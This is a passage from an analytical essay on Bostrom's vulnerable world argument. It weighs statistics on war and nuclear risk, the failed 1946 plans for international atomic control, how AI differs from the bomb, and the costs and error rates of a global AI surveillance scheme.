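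Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a much longer record of 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least five million came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52 per cent. When Cirillo and Taleb scale past death tolls to today's population, as Pinker does, the average interval shrinks to 35 years and the chance falls to 18 per cent, still too high to prove a change. They conclude that the data neither support nor refute a decline.

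Scholars disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Deaths per head are the right measure of a person's chance of dying in a war, but they are a less suitable test of whether the causes of war have weakened. Clauset points out that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) reviews a 2019 book by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller and says its central finding is that interstate war has become neither more nor less frequent overall since 1816. The frequency of conflicts between states, a broader category, varied more. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), Braumoeller writes that the median rate at which these conflicts began quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the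 Cold War, leaving aside the world wars, and then fell by more than half. According to Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, he also found that about two wars per century engulfed the whole international system over five centuries. At that rate, or 2 per cent a year, there is a 24 per cent chance of going seventy years without one.

Reiter himself was more hopeful. He noted in July 2020 that, with the arguable exception of the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, for the first time since before Napoleon. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 months later.

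Pinker does not accept that he mistook luck for progress. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, he says that his book spends 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends in war, and a dozen more on the outsized role of the largest wars. Pinker (2012) had already argued that nobody can rule out an improbable catastrophe, but that admitting this is different from denying the trend. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) gives him some statistical support. It examined 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007 and found that the distribution of battle deaths probably did shift for the better, most likely around 1950. Its method uses wars of all sizes, not only the largest. The date is uncertain, since *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910, 1965 and 1994 as other candidates from various studies.

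So wars in general may well have become less deadly since 1950. But P2 is about the rare, extremely large wars, and the record contains very little information about those. Even the Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity by Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, a fifth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The highest share for any conflict in their data is 19 per cent, for the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, which lasted almost a century and whose death toll nobody can check. In two thousand years without a world authority, war has very rarely, if ever, reached that threshold, so the case for P2 has to be that new weapons will change this.

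### What does surviving the nuclear age prove?

Nuclear weapons are the best test so far. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, but someone easily could have. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the radar and satellite data and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would begin with so few and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

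Bostrom gives an example of a different danger, loss of control. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases".

Estimates of how close the world came to nuclear war vary widely. President Kennedy put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites a 2013 study by Lundgren that used data on near misses to estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war.

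Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are only limited evidence that the annual risk is low. If the risk is *p* each year, the chance of getting through 81 years without a war is (1 − *p*)^81. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.6 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent level the record excludes only annual risks above about 3.6 per cent.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in a century |
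|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Survival is only weak evidence for the lower figures. Peace for 81 years is about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent as it is if the risk is 1 per cent. Someone who began by finding those two risks equally plausible should now give the higher one about a one-in-three chance of being right.

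The evidence may be weaker still because of survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only from the cases that survived it. Suppose each of a hundred planets has an even chance that a nuclear war will kill everyone there within 81 years. About fifty would still have inhabitants at the end, and all of their records would show no such war. If nuclear war always killed everyone, no one could ever observe any other record. The bias is much smaller for lesser disasters. A war that just reached Bostrom's threshold would kill 15 per cent of humanity and leave 85 per cent alive to record it, so the calculation is nearly as informative as it looks for wars of that size.

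The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the risk was very low all along. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of war so obvious that even aggressive leaders become careful. Mueller thinks that by 1945 the major powers no longer wanted another world war and would probably have avoided one without the bomb. On this view the false alarms are reassuring, because people caught the machine's mistake each time. But both explanations concern leaders' deliberate choices, and they are less convincing for accidents and misread signals. Harmless alarms are also compatible with considerable danger. If there had been twenty serious alarms and no war, the chance of war each time could still have been as high as 14 per cent, by the same 95 per cent standard.

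Much of the case for P2 therefore depends on the annual risk of nuclear war, which nobody knows. If it has been around 1 per cent, governments have spent eight decades tolerating a danger that would probably end in catastrophe within a century. If it has been 0.1 per cent or less, deterrence between sovereign states has worked fairly well, though it would not stop an attacker who welcomes death.

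### When do states cooperate?

States have solved some global problems with no authority above them. Smallpox was killing around two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the campaign during the Cold War, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Every country gained from eradication and had nothing to gain from keeping the disease at home.

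The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a party to it but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. According to Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, the programme produced smallpox as a weapon. The Soviet government had helped eradicate smallpox, but it then prepared to use the virus in war because secret stocks could give it a military advantage, which the disease in circulation never had.

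Countries have cooperated more successfully on protecting the ozone layer than on climate change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Only a few companies made them, substitutes soon became affordable, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Fossil fuels run most of the world economy. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Bostrom finds the climate record discouraging for harder problems.

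Successful cooperation can also be temporary. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding limit for the first time in decades.

Anyone can pick cases to suit an argument, so it helps to look at what treaties achieve on average. Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 earlier studies to do this in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Poirier and Hoffman explain the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, though in some cases there were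 too few rigorous studies to detect one. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with a rise in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is weak support for a guardian because few of the treaties had enforcement mechanisms. ABC 17 News reports that only two of the five environmental treaties in the study had them, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The study therefore could not test whether enforcement helps in security, the area that matters most to the vulnerable world argument.

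Other results count against the idea that only force makes states keep their agreements. Poirier told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, and that agreements among about five countries or fewer seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members. Poirier and Hoffman add that treaties showed larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from the later entry into force, which suggests that negotiating itself changes how governments behave.

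The political economist Elinor Ostrom explained why cooperation of this kind can last. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) documented communities that shared pastures or fisheries without ruining them, even though they had neither government control nor private ownership, which many theorists had assumed were the only ways to prevent ruin. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined offenders and kept half the money, so he had a reason to look for them. The arrangements that lasted generally had clear limits on who could use the resource, rules users could help change, monitors who answered to those users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences.

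These conditions help explain the mixed record among states. The ozone treaty covered identifiable producers and penalized countries that stayed out, while Soviet biologists worked where no outsider could see them. Ostrom's examples are still an imperfect guide to relations between states, because her villagers lived under governments that could protect their arrangements. Starting with small penalties and raising them for repeat offences also works only if the community survives the first offence. An extra cow does little harm to a pasture, but a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people.

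P2 is therefore most convincing for problems in which cheating benefits the cheater, is easy to hide and does irreparable harm. States have a poor record with such problems, and many black balls would be among them. For problems without those features, Bostrom's inference from past failure is much too hasty. P2 is also less convincing about policing than about global governance. Bostrom sees governments' power to monitor their own citizens growing much faster than any capacity to govern the world, so the gap in policing might close without a new authority.

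### Could the same states build a guardian?

The failures of real institutions favour a guardian only if one that people could actually build would do better. To create it by consent, states that could not agree to scrap their missiles would have to agree on an authority able to take those missiles away and police their citizens. They would be giving up far more power than under any treaty they have rejected. The worse their record of cooperation, the less likely they are to do this. If they did become able to agree on such an authority, they could probably also agree on strict inspections and verified disarmament, which would require them to give up less.

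Supporters of a guardian have a partial answer. Governments must keep choosing to comply with a treaty, while founding an authority takes one major agreement. A government that would not disarm on a rival's promise might do so if the authority could compel them both. But this benefit would begin only once the authority was strong enough to compel states. Until then, every state would have the same reason to hide some weapons as it has under a treaty, and the last to disarm would have the greatest advantage.

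Alternatively, one power could impose the arrangement. Bostrom accepts that this could be faster, but notes that a state able to do it would already be so dominant that a weak form of global governance would presumably exist. No state is that dominant today. One that tried to become so would give its rivals a reason to attack while they still could, which might create the Type-2a danger the guardian was supposed to remove.

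A supreme authority would not guarantee peace. Of the 65 conflicts that Uppsala University counted in 2025, 57 took place within states, where a government already claimed the right to rule. Cirillo and Taleb include the mass killings under Stalin and Mao in their record of violent conflict. States with great power over their own people also fought the bloodiest wars against each other. A world authority might end war between states, but fighting could resume as civil war if the authority lost the loyalty of a large region.

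## What became of the proposals for world government after 1945?

The closest precedent for the vulnerable world argument comes from the first years of the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb, and some of the best-known thinkers of the time, concluded that only an authority above national governments could save civilization from it. In 1946 the United States government proposed such an authority, limited to atomic energy. The plan failed within months, but the catastrophe its supporters feared has not happened.

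### One world or none

The slogan "One World or None" was the subtitle of The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), an editorial dated twelve days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The next year it became the title of an essay collection that Masters (1946) edited with the physicist Katharine Way. The contributors included Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard. Time's *World War III Preview* called the book a "calm, hair-raising warning". It cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, Ivan Oelrich's introduction to a 2007 reissue.

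The scientists started from two claims. The first was that no government could keep secret how to build the bomb, since any technically advanced country with enough resources could repeat the work. The second was that no defence would be good enough once a single aircraft or missile could destroy a city. If both claims were true, every major power would soon be able to destroy the others' cities.

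In *To Stalin*, a 1947 article, Szilard reprinted parts of a memorandum he had written in March 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. He argued that the United States had been strong because it could outproduce every other country in tanks and aircraft. This advantage would disappear, since once a country had enough bombs to destroy its enemy's cities, more would add little. Each side would then fear that the other might strike first, and "no amount of good will" might be enough to prevent a war. In Bostrom's terms, this is a Type-2a vulnerability. Another contributor to the book, the physicist Edward Condon, anticipated the Type-1 case by describing how modern technology would let small groups, or even individuals, do enormous damage.

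These were good reasons to think the world was in danger, but much weaker reasons to think the only choice was between a world authority and ruin. P2 and P3 have to fill the same gap in the modern argument.

### How much authority?

The scientists disagreed about what "one world" meant. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb, four of them wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics for advice on setting up a world government. Inkstick quotes their view that nations must surrender "all of their external sovereignty", including the power to declare war and keep armies. More than 100 people replied.

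Einstein proposed something nearly as strong in an article of October 1945, available through Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and hand over all their military forces to it. To reduce Soviet distrust, the Soviet government would write the first draft of the constitution, and three negotiators, one from each country, would settle the final version. Smaller nations could then join or stay out. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that "practical internationalists maintained a polite silence" about the committee of three.

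Einstein thought war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, and he explained why in a post-war manuscript that Vassar College (2025) has put online. When the United States gained an ally or a base for its own safety, the Soviet Union saw this as a bid to rule the world and responded in kind. Soviet moves had the same effect on the Americans.

Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. P6 rests on the same judgement about an AI guardian, and Einstein, like Goertzel, did not work out the comparison in detail. His world government could also have intervened wherever a minority oppressed a majority, and he named Spain and Argentina as cases. He acknowledged that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but exempted it because he did not think its internal conditions threatened peace. Any scheme that needed Soviet consent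 would have had to make this exemption, so the rules would have applied least to the most powerful states.

Einstein later said that no member of a world government should be free to leave, and that civil war was therefore a risk (reproduced in The Dish's *Einstein Writes*, 2008). Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, had already raised this problem in a 1945 letter to Einstein. He pointed out that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it is to build a federal authority over societies with very different values.

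In a June 1946 article quoted in Bunk's *Power / Retrieval*, Oppenheimer nevertheless agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. The Global Governance Forum says that in these years he supported world government "in the field of nuclear weapons". He wanted to begin with a single technology that every nation had reason to fear, whereas Einstein thought that small steps would only prolong the distrust.

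Szilard's memorandum asked for less than either of them. He suggested that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly control atomic materials, first in their own territory and then everywhere. If countries gave up atomic power, inspectors would need to do little more than track uranium ore. If countries kept it, American and British agents would have to move freely around the Soviet Union, enter any factory and secretly employ Soviet informants, and Soviet agents would need the same rights in the West. Szilard admitted that these controls could not stop a great power determined to fight. But nobody would have bombs ready, and the other countries would treat any obstruction of the inspectors as a declaration of war, so they would have time to arm.

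### Russell's threat

In *The Atomic Bomb*, an article he was still writing when he heard about Nagasaki, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs and enough troops to guard the world's uranium. He feared that this was "Utopian", because the United States and the Soviet Union would each insist on keeping the means to destroy the other. He suggested, as a less desirable alternative, that the Americans could use their temporary monopoly to force every country outside their own alliance to disarm. He wrote that the "one or two wars" this might take "would be brief".

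Russell also argued against relying on inspection. The Spectator (1947) reported that he accepted that inspectors might prevent countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but asked what would prevent it once a war had started. This is a serious objection to schemes like Szilard's, since people would still know how to build the bomb after every country had disarmed. Russell's answer was a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons.

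Scholars still argue about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war outright from calling for it only if the Soviet Union refused international control. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war and only proposed a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. But when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, according to The Spectator (1996), "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

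The distinction matters more for judging Russell's intentions than for judging his policy, because a threat of war has little effect unless the country making it is prepared to fight. Such a war would probably not have been brief. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these early attempts at nuclear control, report that the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet sites, and Soviet armies would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

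Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join without threatening war, go ahead without it if it refused, and keep trying to bring it in. Blitz objects that this would have put off the hardest problem, since the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to a world authority. Einstein's plan could have left the world divided into two armed camps, though Russell's risked the war he wanted to prevent.

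### The official plans

Governments considered only the control of atomic energy. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the American wartime science effort, proposed that countries first share scientific information and then accept United Nations inspections, after which the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December Stalin agreed to the creation of a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the State Department began work on a detailed American proposal.

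The result was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, but Oppenheimer was its main author. His group believed that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant was secretly making material for weapons. But if only an international body could lawfully run such plants, finding a nationally run one would be enough to prove a violation.

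1. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own all uranium and thorium mines and carry out every "dangerous" activity, meaning any with a military use.
2. Countries could still run power stations under licence and inspection. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the planners hoped would be very hard to turn into bombs.
3. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would have all of them if the system collapsed.
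4. The United States would hand over its information, plants and bombs in stages once the authority existed.

The authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because a body that only enforced rules might not recognize a new danger. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would know at once and could use those on their own, so the planners did not rely on punishment.

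President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. The Global Governance Forum notes that Baruch thought an early warning was not enough, and he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry. He asked for a survey of Soviet resources at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage.

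The order of these steps gave the Americans an advantage. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic progress and of its uranium supplies, and would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have withdrawn after the survey and lost little.

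Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing its order so that disarmament came first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would therefore have had to disarm before it could reliably find out whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept.

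Baruch made the veto his main point of dispute, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war with it whatever the voting rules were. They were right, and the same is true of any world authority whose strongest members keep their own armies.

In December 1946 the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, the abstentions had the effect of a veto.

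### Why did the talks fail?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

The most basic obstacle was that inspection could not make both sides safe. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and the United States could then have bombed them. With less access, they might have missed a secret programme, and Stalin already had one. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Disputes over Eastern Europe and Iran, and news of Soviet atomic spying, made trust even harder to build.

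Much of the American support was also weak or cynical. Some officials wanted to satisfy a worried public and make sure the Soviet Union took the blame if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda and hoped to learn about the American programme.

Secrecy made the arms race seem less urgent than it was. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and he could dismiss critics by saying they had not seen the classified evidence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Even American planners did not know how many bombs their own country had. In January 1946 one group assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had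 about seven.

The policymakers often had other concerns. Truman picked Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him, and Baruch rewrote the proposal partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. The scientists were also wrong about how well denaturing would work, and they never settled whether the United Nations would destroy the existing bombs or keep them.

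According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the proposals failed, but that Americans also had to ask why they themselves had failed in something so important to them. He thought their government should have approached the Soviet leaders directly at the highest level.

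Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from a single episode, whose outcome one large shock might have changed. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Still, the failure is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to create a global guardian by consent. The negotiations failed even though the proposed authority would have controlled only one technology, which few sites in the world could then produce, and the negotiators had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to two cities. However, conditions were unusually bad in one respect, because only one side had the bomb, which made it very hard to find an exchange that both would regard as fair.

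### Can fear create a government?

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought that world government would have failed even with better diplomacy. In his 1949 essay *The Illusion of World Government*, he argued that nobody can create a government by decree, except through tyranny, and that governments have limited power to unite people who are not already a community. Most people obey the law because of shared loyalties and habits, so the police only have to deal with a minority. Supporters often cited the American Constitution as a model, but Niebuhr replied that the states had already become a union by fighting a war together, and that the Constitution only made it a closer one.

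He did not think that fear of the bomb could replace this sense of community. Peoples had often united against a common enemy, but he knew of none that had formed a community because they feared each other. The events of 1946 fit this view, since fear of atomic war gave both superpowers a reason to want more bombs.

But Niebuhr's argument is less convincing against a body with one narrow task. Inspecting reactors requires much less loyalty than collecting taxes or raising an army. Many rulers have also conquered a territory and then built a nation through schools, roads and common laws. Niebuhr allowed that force could create a government, so his argument does not rule out a guardian that one power imposes on the rest, though it implies that such a guardian would begin as a tyranny.

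Two later scholars agreed with the atomic scientists that a world of separate nuclear-armed states is not safe, but disagreed with each other about the remedy. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in *Bounding Power* (2007), argues that a world state holding all the nuclear weapons would be a grave danger because nobody could restrain it. He would rather have states bind one another through far-reaching arms control, with no ruler above them. The historian Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), replies that states which kept their sovereignty could still cheat or rearm, so only a real world state would remove the danger.

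Craig's reply renews Russell's objection to inspection, which neither Deudney's plan nor a world state would fully answer. If a world state broke up in a civil war, the factions would know how to build nuclear weapons and might already have some. Deudney's plan, like Szilard's, depends on rearmament being slow and visible enough for other states to react, while Craig's depends on the world state staying united and well governed for as long as people know how to build nuclear weapons.

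### What happened instead?

Governments created much weaker institutions than the scientists had wanted. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Summerscales describes the agency as a weaker version of the Atomic Development Authority. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's mines or plants. By then uranium had turned out to be more common than anyone had thought in 1946, so owning every mine was no longer practical.

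The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for the time being but required them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling also let governments watch one another from a distance, which eased but did not remove the problem that had made inspection so difficult in 1946.

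In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five recognised by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. But the system has sometimes failed. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Summerscales writes that Eisenhower's programme gave some countries, including India and Pakistan, help with peaceful nuclear technology, which they later put to military use.

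The slogan "one world or none" included no date, so no number of peaceful years could refute it, but some of its supporters did give dates. Russell said in 1945 that humanity had only a "few years" to choose the better path. Szilard wrote in 1947 that war might become unavoidable if relations kept getting worse for six more months. In his 1945 memorandum, he had hoped that a system of control would give the world "a chance of living through this century without having our cities destroyed". The century ended without the system he wanted, and no atomic bomb had destroyed a city since 1945.

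These forecasts were too pessimistic, even though some of the people who made them understood the weapon better than almost anyone. In 2007 Oelrich concluded that "world government is not necessary to address nuclear dangers". Deterrence, inspections and a treaty with many gaps have so far been enough, although near misses and survivorship bias make it hard to know how much was luck. Anyone who now says that a guardian is the only alternative to ruin should explain why that judgement is more reliable this time.

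The scientists may also have been wrong mainly about the kind of world they would live in. Oelrich points out that they did not foresee the Cold War, in which two blocs deterred each other. They imagined several wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances, where deterrence would be less dependable. Oelrich thought the world was moving in that direction.

Even complete success in controlling nuclear weapons would not answer much of the vulnerable world argument. The non-proliferation system works as well as it does because bomb material is hard to make, so inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of sites. Neither that system nor deterrence would offer much protection against easy nukes. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that Type-2a dangers do not always require a world authority, but it provides little evidence about Type-1 dangers.

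### How does AI differ from the bomb?

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history partly to learn how governments might control AI, but they list several differences between AI and nuclear technology, most of which make AI harder to control. States paid for and ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead the development of AI. AI research is more public and international, it costs less to enter the field, and the technology is already in use across the world economy. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away and restrict nuclear materials without disrupting much of industry, but detection and restriction are both harder with AI.

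The dangers of AI are also harder to show. In 1946 people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas the risk of an AI accident is subtler and the argument for it depends more on theory. AI accidents may be harder to prevent, because AI, unlike a bomb or a power station, is a complex system that adapts to its surroundings.

A few differences between 1946 and today favour cooperation. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and that the powers knew much more about each other.

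Zaidi and Dafoe also point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that makes the nuclear precedent less reassuring. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its strength, so it can safely stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a country's power. If there is none, rival states may never reach a stalemate like the one that helped prevent nuclear war.

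## Could AI surveillance stop every attack?

Suppose a world authority were created despite the obstacles that defeated the 1946 plans. P4 is the premise that its monitoring and enforcement powers would protect civilization against most black balls. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, the authority would have to catch individuals before they acted, and Bostrom considers what it would take to watch everyone.

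### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his illustration the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. The scheme has four steps.

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover several directions. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and vehicles.
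2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

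Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system. He also includes some protections. Software would blur intimate body parts, and could hide faces and name tags until an investigation needed them. AI and human supervisors would monitor the officers. In a footnote, he suggests showing an anonymous clip to a hundred randomly chosen citizens and giving the authorities the full version only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

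Bostrom writes that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Covering about 8.2 billion people would cost US$1.15 trillion, or about 0.96 per cent of today's world GDP of roughly US$120 trillion at market exchange rates, so his claim narrowly holds. In 2019 the share would have been about 1.2 per cent at market rates, and under 1 per cent only after adjusting for price differences between countries.

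But US$140 is a price at which the scheme would be affordable, and Bostrom does not estimate what it would cost. It works out at 38 cents a day to cover the device, the connection, the computing and the staff. Staff alone could use up the whole amount. If an officer takes two minutes to check a clip and works 1,800 hours a year, the world would need about 1.8 million officers for the AI to forward one harmless clip per person per month. For one per person per day, it would need 55 million, who would cost US$1.1 trillion at US$20,000 each. However, Bostrom expects large savings, since the system could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

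### How many attacks would get through?

If one person in a million attempts an attack, the guardian faces about 8,200 attempts. Stopping 99 per cent of them would leave 82 successful attacks. If each used an easy nuke that killed a million people, 82 million would die. That is about 1 per cent of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, although the loss of 82 major cities might still cut world GDP by half. So a system that stopped 99 per cent of attacks might save civilization from weapons that destroy one city at a time.

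It would be useless against a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes out of 8,200 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.82 | 56% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

If *m* is the share of attempts that the system misses, the chance that at least one of 8,200 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *m*)^8,200. To keep this below 1 per cent, the system can miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. Even that might not be enough, because if 8,200 people tried every year, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would add up to 63 per cent over a century.

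Several safeguards together could in theory reach this standard. If the tags, checks on purchases and monitoring of computers each independently missed one attempt in a hundred, only one in a million would get past all three. But their failures would probably not be independent. A corrupt official might be able to switch off all three, and a patient attacker who knew how to look innocent might evade all three.

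Nobody could confirm that a system was this good, either. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one attempt in 800,000, testers would have to stage about 2.4 million realistic attacks and see it stop every one. Real attackers would then look for weaknesses the tests had not covered.

Stopping every attack is far easier if few people have the means to carry one out. If only 30,000 people could do so, and one in a million of them tried each year, stopping 99 per cent of attempts would leave a yearly risk of about 0.03 per cent. Imperfect surveillance could therefore add a great deal to controls on materials and laboratories, but it could not replace those controls if they failed. This is a problem for the vulnerable world argument, which justifies universal surveillance on the grounds that narrower controls might fail.

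### How many innocent people would it accuse?

A system that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people worldwide would accuse about 8.2 million, or roughly 1,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The system would accuse about ten times that many.

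To meet that standard, the system could flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000, assuming it also caught every plotter. That limit applies to the whole period of surveillance. If the AI reassessed everyone daily for a year, it could raise only one false alarm in about 3.7 million daily assessments.

The ratio of false alarms to real cases gets worse as plotters become rarer. If only one person in a billion were plotting, there would still be 8.2 million false alarms but only about eight real cases, or about a million innocent people flagged for each plotter. Statisticians call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. In the original example, 99.9 per cent of the people flagged are innocent, even though the system never misses a plotter and correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people.

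How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. They might spend a minute answering a question over the tag's audio link, or years in prison. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1 per cent, 99 innocent people would be imprisoned for every plotter, which is almost the ratio he expects a frightened public to accept. In footnotes, he suggests milder options, such as keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment or requiring only people on a watchlist to wear tags.

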